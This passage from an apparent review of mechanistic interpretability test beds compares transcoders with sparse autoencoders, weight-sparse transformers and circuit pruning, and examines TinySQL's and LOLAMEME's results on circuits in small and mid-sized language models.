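One objection is that the transcoder has the same form as the layer it imitates. Both multiply the input by a matrix, keep the eight largest results and multiply them by a second matrix. If the transcoder copied the layer's weights, its error would be almost zero.

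Korznikov and colleagues reply that the transcoder's task is harder, since it isn't given the output it has to produce and must learn keys as well as values. They add that the data suit the SAE perfectly, because every output is a sparse sum of fixed vectors, and the SAE's decoder could contain exactly those vectors. They are right about the decoder, but the encoder still has to identify which eight vectors went into the sum. With 8,192 overlapping vectors, a single matrix multiplication can easily pick the wrong ones, as in the SynthSAEBench example where the "French" direction matched a mixture of "animal" and "dog" better than either of those directions did. The transcoder doesn't face this problem because it is given the layer's input, from which the layer itself selects neurons by a matrix multiplication.

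Their second reply is experimental. They retrained both methods with different sparsity rules, so that the transcoder no longer matched the layer exactly:

| Rule | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder scored better every time, and the scores hardly varied across three seeds, so its advantage doesn't depend on an exact match. But all of these transcoders have the same width as the layer and the same basic structure of one matrix, a selection and another matrix, and this shared structure may explain most of the gap. An MLP in an ordinary language model has no small set of active neurons for a transcoder to match.

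The transcoder's failure to recover the units accurately may be more informative than its win. It could have represented the layer exactly, and it predicted the outputs with an error of about 1%, yet its directions were on average about 45° from the true ones. Its match with the keys was worse, at 0.564. Since a transcoder can predict outputs well without recovering the units accurately, even under such favourable conditions, its low prediction error on a real language model is poor evidence that it has found the model's units.

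The table also adds to the conflicting results on SAE designs. Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best in SynthSAEBench but come last here. TopK SAEs may have an advantage here because the model itself uses TopK.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that methods that imitate a computation may recover features more reliably in general. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives a reason for caution. In a toy model that computes logical functions, cross-layer transcoders, the kind Anthropic used on Claude 3.5 Haiku, could produce the right output but explain it wrongly, by replacing a calculation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. A test on a single layer can't detect this, but the Sparse Transformer could be used to look for it because it has five layers with known neurons.

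### Squeezing the sparse layer into a dense one

According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons in ordinary models are polysemantic because a narrow dense layer approximates a much wider sparse one. Korznikov and colleagues deliberately created this situation by training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the Sparse Transformer's middle layer, which has 8,192. The dense layer's error was 7.8% of the variance.

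They then measured how active each dense neuron was, on average, when a given sparse neuron fired. For a typical sparse neuron, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the total activity, while a typical dense neuron's total was spread more widely, with about 150 sparse neurons accounting for 80% of it. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons that fire on "own", "they", "together" and "upon", and that promote quite different continuations.

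The figure of 150 mostly follows from the 20. There are eight sparse neurons for every dense one, so if each sparse neuron involves 20 dense neurons, each dense neuron must be involved with about 8 × 20 = 160 sparse ones. It is more interesting that the 20 is so small, since the dense layer could have spread each feature over all its neurons. Sparse neurons that often fire together also tended to share dense neurons, which fits the overlap between related words in Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder. The weights of a dense neuron resembled a weighted average of its sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled version.

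This experiment shows what superposition looks like when a layer has to compress known features. Ordinary training may not produce the same thing, because the dense layer was trained only to copy a sparse one, not to predict text.

Researchers could, however, compare transcoders and SAEs more fairly by training both on the dense copy. Neither would share the dense copy's form, and the results could still be scored against the original 8,192 neurons. Korznikov and colleagues don't report this comparison.

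### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

A year earlier, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had tried a different kind of sparsity. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest entries of every matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

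Few neurons are active at once in the Sparse Transformer, but each one reads from and writes to all 256 dimensions of the residual stream. Its neurons can therefore have a huge number of accidental connections, like the interference weights in Turner and colleagues' one-layer model. In a weight-sparse model, by contrast, a neuron connects to only a few dimensions. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a forum post about the OpenAI project, describes the removal of interference weights as the big advantage of weight sparsity.

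Gao and colleagues tested their models on 20 simple coding tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In one model's circuit for this task, two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One detects any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss.

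Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, largely reproduced the difference in circuit size but questioned whether the circuits were faithful to the model. He gave the pruning method a nonsense task, to predict "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, and it found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. A sensible task with the same names took about 10 nodes. Some nodes also had different meanings in the circuit and in the full model, including one that detected questions only after pruning. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but leaves open whether weight-sparse training is a good idea. He mostly set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, and he suspects that using averages may give more faithful circuits.

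Normalisation was part of the problem. Pruning shrinks the residual stream and the final normalisation scales it back up, so the few remaining nodes have an exaggerated effect. When Drori held the scaling at its original values, the circuits had to be much larger. The Sparse Transformer also has normalisation, and Korznikov and colleagues don't report holding the scaling fixed, so their 11-neuron and 12-neuron circuits might be too small for the same reason.

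A test that doesn't involve pruning gives better evidence for weight sparsity. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if, on text the language model hadn't seen, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid most of the damage. In OpenAI's model, 15% of the non-zero weights had a rule that passed reliably. In a sparse model that Drori trained on simple stories, 9.6% did, compared with 1.5% in a dense model of the same architecture. Sparse training helps, but most of the non-zero weights still have no short explanation.

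### From sparse networks to ordinary ones

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build leading models this way. The value of sparse models depends largely on whether they resemble dense ones, and the team looked for links in two ways.

One test used a sparse circuit to predict a dense model's mistakes. To choose between closing a list with one bracket or two, the sparse model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. This average should fall as the list gets longer. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which might be too weak for the model to treat the list as nested. The sparse model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Long lists could cause errors in a dense model for other reasons, though,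 so the shared weakness is only suggestive evidence of a shared mechanism.

The other was to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations before every attention and MLP layer. Training required the dense model's predictions to be preserved when part of the computation passed through the sparse model. The researchers then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, a single value, and translated the change back. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues chose both values by hand and call the results preliminary. The results show that some of the dense model's features can be translated into a sparse form. But because the sparse model had learned to match this dense model, they provide little evidence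 about whether a sparse model trained independently, as the Sparse Transformer was, would develop the same features.

Other work starts from a pretrained dense model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones and treats each dimension between them as a unit. In models of up to 27 billion parameters, the resulting circuits typically had fewer connections than those based on transcoders at the same accuracy. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) proposes fine-tuning pretrained models to make their attention sparse. Both approaches stay closer to the model of interest, but neither provides a ground truth for checking the units or circuits found.

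Making a dense network sparse after training may not simplify it. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from an image classifier and retrained it. Its circuits contained fewer weights, but only because the whole network did, and they had slightly more nodes. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because Zhang used a vision model and didn't train it to be sparse from the start. It does mean that having few connections is weak evidence of a simple computation.

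Ordinary models might also be less tangled than the comparison with sparse ones suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that circuits in ordinary language models are about as sparse when described with MLP neurons as with SAE latents. A commenter on Drori's post suspects that this work has the same problem with ablations, but hadn't checked.

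The Sparse Transformer can stand in for a dense model on some questions but not others. It still has superposition in its residual stream, where each layer's 8,192 value vectors share 256 dimensions. If SAEs fail to separate those vectors, they may well struggle with the more crowded residual streams of large models. But its neurons are specialised because training forced them to be, so we can't use it to learn what the natural units of a dense MLP are, or whether such units exist. The ranking of transcoders above SAEs is the least safe result to generalise to dense models, because it might depend on this forced specialisation.

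Models with built-in units can also be large. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. It passes its predictions through a layer of labelled concepts, drawn from a library of over 33,000. Guide Labs reports that it comes within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. However, the concept layer sits between the transformer and the output, and a separate channel carries whatever the concepts miss. As a test bed, the model would therefore offer labelled units at only one point, and the transformer layers before it would be as hard to check as those in any other model.

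## TinySQL: one task at graded difficulty, in models from 33 million to 1 billion parameters

TinySQL simplifies the task but uses ordinary pretrained models, whereas the other three test beds rely on specially built networks or artificial activations. In *TinySQL*, Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models of three sizes to turn English questions into database queries, using a series of increasingly difficult datasets. Because these are natural models, researchers know which query a model should write but not which circuit writes it.

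### Why database queries?

SQL is the standard language for requesting data from a database. In TinySQL, the model reads a question and a schema, which lists a table's name and its fields (columns), and writes the SQL query. For example, given the question "show me the type and date from the orders table" and a schema for the table "orders" with the fields "type" and "date", it should write `SELECT type, date FROM orders`.

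The input is English, so the model must handle some of the variety of natural language. The output is formal, so a program can check it, and many English phrases correspond to fixed pieces of SQL, such as "how many" to COUNT. Harrasse and colleagues built their own data because they considered existing collections too complex and noisy for interpretability. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* independently reports noise in BIRD, a well-known collection. An audit of 2,500 BIRD training examples found errors in the questions, the background information and many of the reference queries.

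Harrasse and colleagues treat the query their generator produces as the single answer to each question, but that query isn't always good SQL. In one example, "latest skills and location" becomes a request for the maximum of "skills" alongside an ordinary list of locations. Many databases would reject that query because it doesn't say how to group the rows. This matters little for studying circuits, since the model can still learn the generator's rules, but it makes the task less realistic than it sounds.

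### Two kinds of difficulty

The datasets vary in the SQL they require and in the wording of the questions:

| Level | What it adds | Wordings available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selecting fields from a table | Template, synonym, natural |
| 2 | Ordering the results | Template, synonym |
| 3 | Functions such as COUNT and MAX | Template, synonym |
| 4 | Filters, such as salaries above a threshold | Synonym |
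| 5 | Joining two tables | Synonym |

At level 1, "Show me the salary from employees" becomes `SELECT salary FROM employees`. At level 2, "Show employee salaries from highest to lowest" becomes `SELECT salary FROM employees ORDER BY salary DESC`.

The template questions use the exact names in the schema. The synonym questions replace 80% of table names and half of field names with synonyms, such as "earnings" for "salary". Language models wrote the natural questions in freer wording, but the team produced these only for level 1 and trained no models on them. The wording used in training therefore has two levels of difficulty, and both use templates.

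The smallest base model is a two-layer TinyStories model with 33 million parameters and 16 attention heads per layer. The others are Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 24 layers, and Llama-3.2-1B, with 16. All three learned the first three levels well. The percentage of synonym questions for which they wrote exactly the right query was:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 93.0% | 92.0% | 85.6% |
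| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99.5% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.4% |

The models also kept most of their other abilities after fine-tuning. Qwen, for instance, scored 79–87% on general tasks, down from 92%. This makes them more like real language models than InterpBench's single-task networks are.

### A shortcut in the simplest questions

To find out where the small model gets table and field names, the team gave it prompts in which the question and the schema disagreed. After training on level 1 templates, the model took the table name from the schema and the field names from the question. The names in the two places are identical in training, so the model can write a correct query without using the schema's list of fields.

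Synonyms prevent this kind of copying. Tables have 2 to 12 fields, and a query can ask for anywhere from one to all of them. If each field has a 50% chance of being renamed, a model that only copied field names from the question would get about 17% of level 1 queries right, far below the small model's 93%.

However, synonyms don't force the model to read the whole schema. Below level 5 there is only one table, so the model can copy its name from the schema whatever name appears in the question. The fields come from a fixed pool of about 300, so the model could memorise that "earnings" means "salary" and still ignore the schema's list of fields. Repeating the test with conflicting names on a model trained with synonyms would show whether it ignores that list.

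An earlier version of the paper, by Quirke, Neo and colleagues (2025), describes a second shortcut. The first dataset put line breaks in the SQL for readability. The models came to rely on these breaks when processing field names and did poorly on queries with different formatting, so the team removed the breaks. Both cases show that when a test bed is built from templates, a circuit found in its models may implement a shortcut that natural text wouldn't allow.

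### The same method in larger models

The team looked for circuits with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the importance of each connection. For each element of a query, such as the table name or the sort direction, they compared prompts that differed only in that element. They took the ten most important connections in each of 15 batches and kept those that recurred in every batch, or in 80% of batches for level 3. Finally, they set all attention heads not attached to these connections to zero, left the MLPs intact, and measured accuracy on template questions:

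| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Attention kept | Accuracy | Random circuits of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | Level 1 | Level 1 | 14 of 32 heads | 85.4% | 54.6% |
| TinyStories-33M | Level 3 | Level 1 | 19 of 32 heads | 97.6% | 82.8% |
| TinyStories-33M | Level 3 | Level 2 | 16 of 32 heads | 74.6% | 57.8% |
| TinyStories-33M | Level 3 | Level 3 | 18 of 32 heads | 78.3% | 66.7% |
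| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Level 1 | Level 1 | 14 of 24 layers | 71.6% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Level 1 | Level 1 | 14 of 16 layers | 82% | – |

In the small model, the selected heads did better than random ones every time, but they made up about half of the model's heads. Random circuits of similar size reached 82.8%, so the 97.6% is less impressive than it looks.

In the two larger models, keeping only the selected heads gave an accuracy of 5–10%. Most of the top connections ran between MLPs, so the method had selected very few heads. The team therefore kept every head in a layer if the method had selected any of them. This raised accuracy, but it meant keeping 14 of Llama's 16 layers, which hardly narrows down where the computation happens.

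The gap between toy models and real language models thus appears within a single test bed. The questions and the method stay the same here, unlike in Adhikari's comparison with GPT-2 small, so the drop to 5–10% must come from the models or from how the method works on them.

The method may be a large part of the problem. The team took ten connections per batch from every model, although Qwen has on the order of 100 times as many possible connections as the TinyStories model. Mueller and colleagues found that EAP could produce faithful circuits in models of up to 8 billion parameters when it could keep more connections, including those between MLPs. TinySQL therefore shows only that EAP stops working in larger models when it is limited to ten connections per batch, which are then converted into a list of heads.

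The models differ in depth, architecture and pretraining data as well as size, and Venkatesh's comparison suggests that architecture can matter more than size. Fine-tuning several sizes from one model family would better isolate the effect of size. The results for the larger models cover only level 1, so they don't show how size and difficulty interact.

### Zeros or averages

Replacing heads' outputs with their averages instead of zeros gave much smaller circuits, including a single-head circuit that reached 99% on level 2. But random circuits of the same size did about as well, so Harrasse and colleagues relied on zeroing.

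Requiring a circuit to beat random circuits is sensible, but when the test zeroes heads, a circuit can pass for the wrong reason. Some of the heads that TinySQL's circuits keep may carry no information about the question and only supply a constant that later layers depend on. InterpBench's zeroing tests raised the same problem.

### When two methods partly agree

The team also derived circuits from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on the outputs of attention heads and on MLP activations, selected the latents that best preserved the model's output, and traced those latents back to heads and neurons. When they zeroed everything else, the small model's accuracy was 81% to 88% on the first three levels, 82% on level 4 and 70% on level 5.

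In Qwen, the SAE circuit reached 88.1% on level 1, compared with 71.6% for EAP, but it may do better partly because it keeps more of the model. The heads listed for it add up to 251 of Qwen's 336, whereas the 14 layers that EAP selected contain 196. Harrasse and colleagues present the SAE circuit as more precise because it selects individual heads instead of whole layers. They also say the best SAE circuits use 20–30% of a model's components, although the figures in their main results range from 35% to 70%.

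With no known circuit to score against, the team measured how many heads the two methods had in common in the small model:

| Trained on, tested on | First layer | Random and EAP circuits, first layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, level 1 | 87.5% | 52.6% | 50% |
| Level 3, level 1 | 70% | 74.9% | 57% |
| Level 3, level 2 | 70% | 54.8% | 50% |
| Level 3, level 3 | 50% | 36.2% | 62.5% |

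Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the SAE circuits consistently overlap with EAP's more than random circuits do. The second row contradicts this, and the last row is doubtful. Both methods kept ten of the 16 heads in that layer, and any two sets of ten must share at least four, or 40%, so the random figure of 36.2% can't come from circuits of that size. Two random sets of ten would share 62.5% on average, which is more than the two methods did.

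The first row is better evidence. The SAE circuit includes seven of the eight first-layer heads that EAP chose, and a random choice of nine heads would do this only about 2% of the time. On a poster about the project, Harrasse and colleagues put the overall agreement at about 60% and conclude that the circuits aren't unique. For circuits that contain half or more of a layer's heads, 60% agreement is close to what chance would produce.

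Even a high overlap would not show that the methods had found the true circuit, because they could share a bias, such as one toward heads with large outputs. Harrasse and colleagues treat the EAP circuit as the ground truth in this comparison, which is hard to justify given how poorly EAP did on InterpBench's known circuits.

A low overlap is also ambiguous, because one method may be wrong or the model may have several sets of heads that can each perform the task. For example, head 11 of the first layer comes first in every list that EAP produced for the small model, but it's missing from all three SAE circuits for the level 3 model in the table. The overlap doesn't show which method is right about this head. Ablating it on its own, and again with possible backup heads removed, would be more informative.

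### Does the circuit change with difficulty?

Graded datasets also let researchers check whether a model uses the same circuit for easy and hard versions of a task. Quirke and colleagues traced the most active SAE latents to attention heads and found heads 1, 8 and 10 of the small model's first layer among the most important at every level. The team suggests the mechanism for handling field names stays largely the same as queries become more complex.

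There are simpler explanations. All versions of the small model started from the same TinyStories model, so they would probably share some heads anyway. The ranking also favours heads with large outputs, and almost the same heads rank highest for table names and for ordering, so these heads may be active whatever the model is processing.

A different experiment by the same team suggests much less consistency. It covered only level 1 questions about tables with three fields. The researchers changed a field name in the prompt, restored one head's original activation, and calculated

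$$\frac{\ell_{\text{restored}} - \ell_{\text{changed}}}{\ell_{\text{original}} - \ell_{\text{changed}}}$$

where *ℓ* is the logit of the right field minus that of the wrong one. If *ℓ* is 4 on the original prompt, −2 on the changed one and 1 after restoring the head, the score is 3/6, so the head accounts for half of the effect. The heads with high scores varied a lot between prompts, even when all of them asked for the first of three fields.

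Other tasks show similar variation. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared 32 variants of four tasks, including versions of indirect object identification with different numbers of people. A circuit found on one variant remained faithful on the others in fewer than half of the comparisons. A circuit for level 1 of TinySQL may therefore not apply to text-to-SQL in general, or even to every question at level 1.

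### LOLAMEME: a synthetic language with facts to memorise

TinySQL always puts the schema in the prompt, so the model never needs to recall facts from training. An earlier test bed from Amazon included this kind of memory. Desai, Guo and Sengamedu (2024), in *LOLAMEME*, generated short programs in two invented languages and trained models to predict what each program would output. A program might look like this:

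`a = 2; b = 1; c = (a/b) + X; e = c * Y; print(e)`

*X* and *Y* are global variables, whose values stay the same throughout the training data. The test programs use these variables without giving their values, so the model must have learned those values in training. If *X* is 3 and *Y* is 4, the answer is 20. Some statements are noise and don't affect the answer. A variable's first letter determines its hidden type, which can change the result of a calculation. Researchers can adjust the number of global variables, the length of names and the number of statements.

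Desai and colleagues used LOLAMEME to compare how often different architectures gave exactly the right answer. On programs with global variables, GPT-2 trained from scratch got 0.7% right and Hyena, which uses convolutions instead of attention, got 14.3%. The best hybrid of the two got 36.3%. On programs without global variables, all of them scored below 1% until the team trained them on 40 million such programs, after which GPT-2 reached 19% and Hyena 67%.

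These comparisons measure what each architecture can learn, not how it computes the answer. The low scores would also make circuits hard to study, since a model that gets 0.7% of answers right may have no working mechanism to find. A graded test bed needs tasks hard enough to be interesting but still within its models' ability, and TinySQL does better on this. Its questions also use real words with related meanings, whereas LOLAMEME's variable names are arbitrary. Adding facts the model must remember to TinySQL, for instance by leaving out the schema of a table that appears often in training, would combine the strengths of both.

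### Related work since TinySQL

Few if any later interpretability studies seem to use TinySQL, but interest in similar tasks has continued. Martian, the company where several of TinySQL's creators work, has offered a $1 million prize for interpretability research focused on code generation, reasoning that code is testable and traceable.

*AttnLink* (2026) tries to identify which parts of a schema a question refers to, the step that TinySQL's synonyms make difficult. It turns the attention of several language models into relevance scores for the parts of the schema, and reports that these scores help to produce correct SQL. If so, attention in larger models contains information about which fields a question needs, even though EAP's top connections in Qwen and Llama mostly bypassed the heads. The models may not use that information when they write a query, however. TinySQL would be a convenient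 place to test whether they do, by ablating the heads with the most informative attention and checking whether the model starts to choose the wrong fields.
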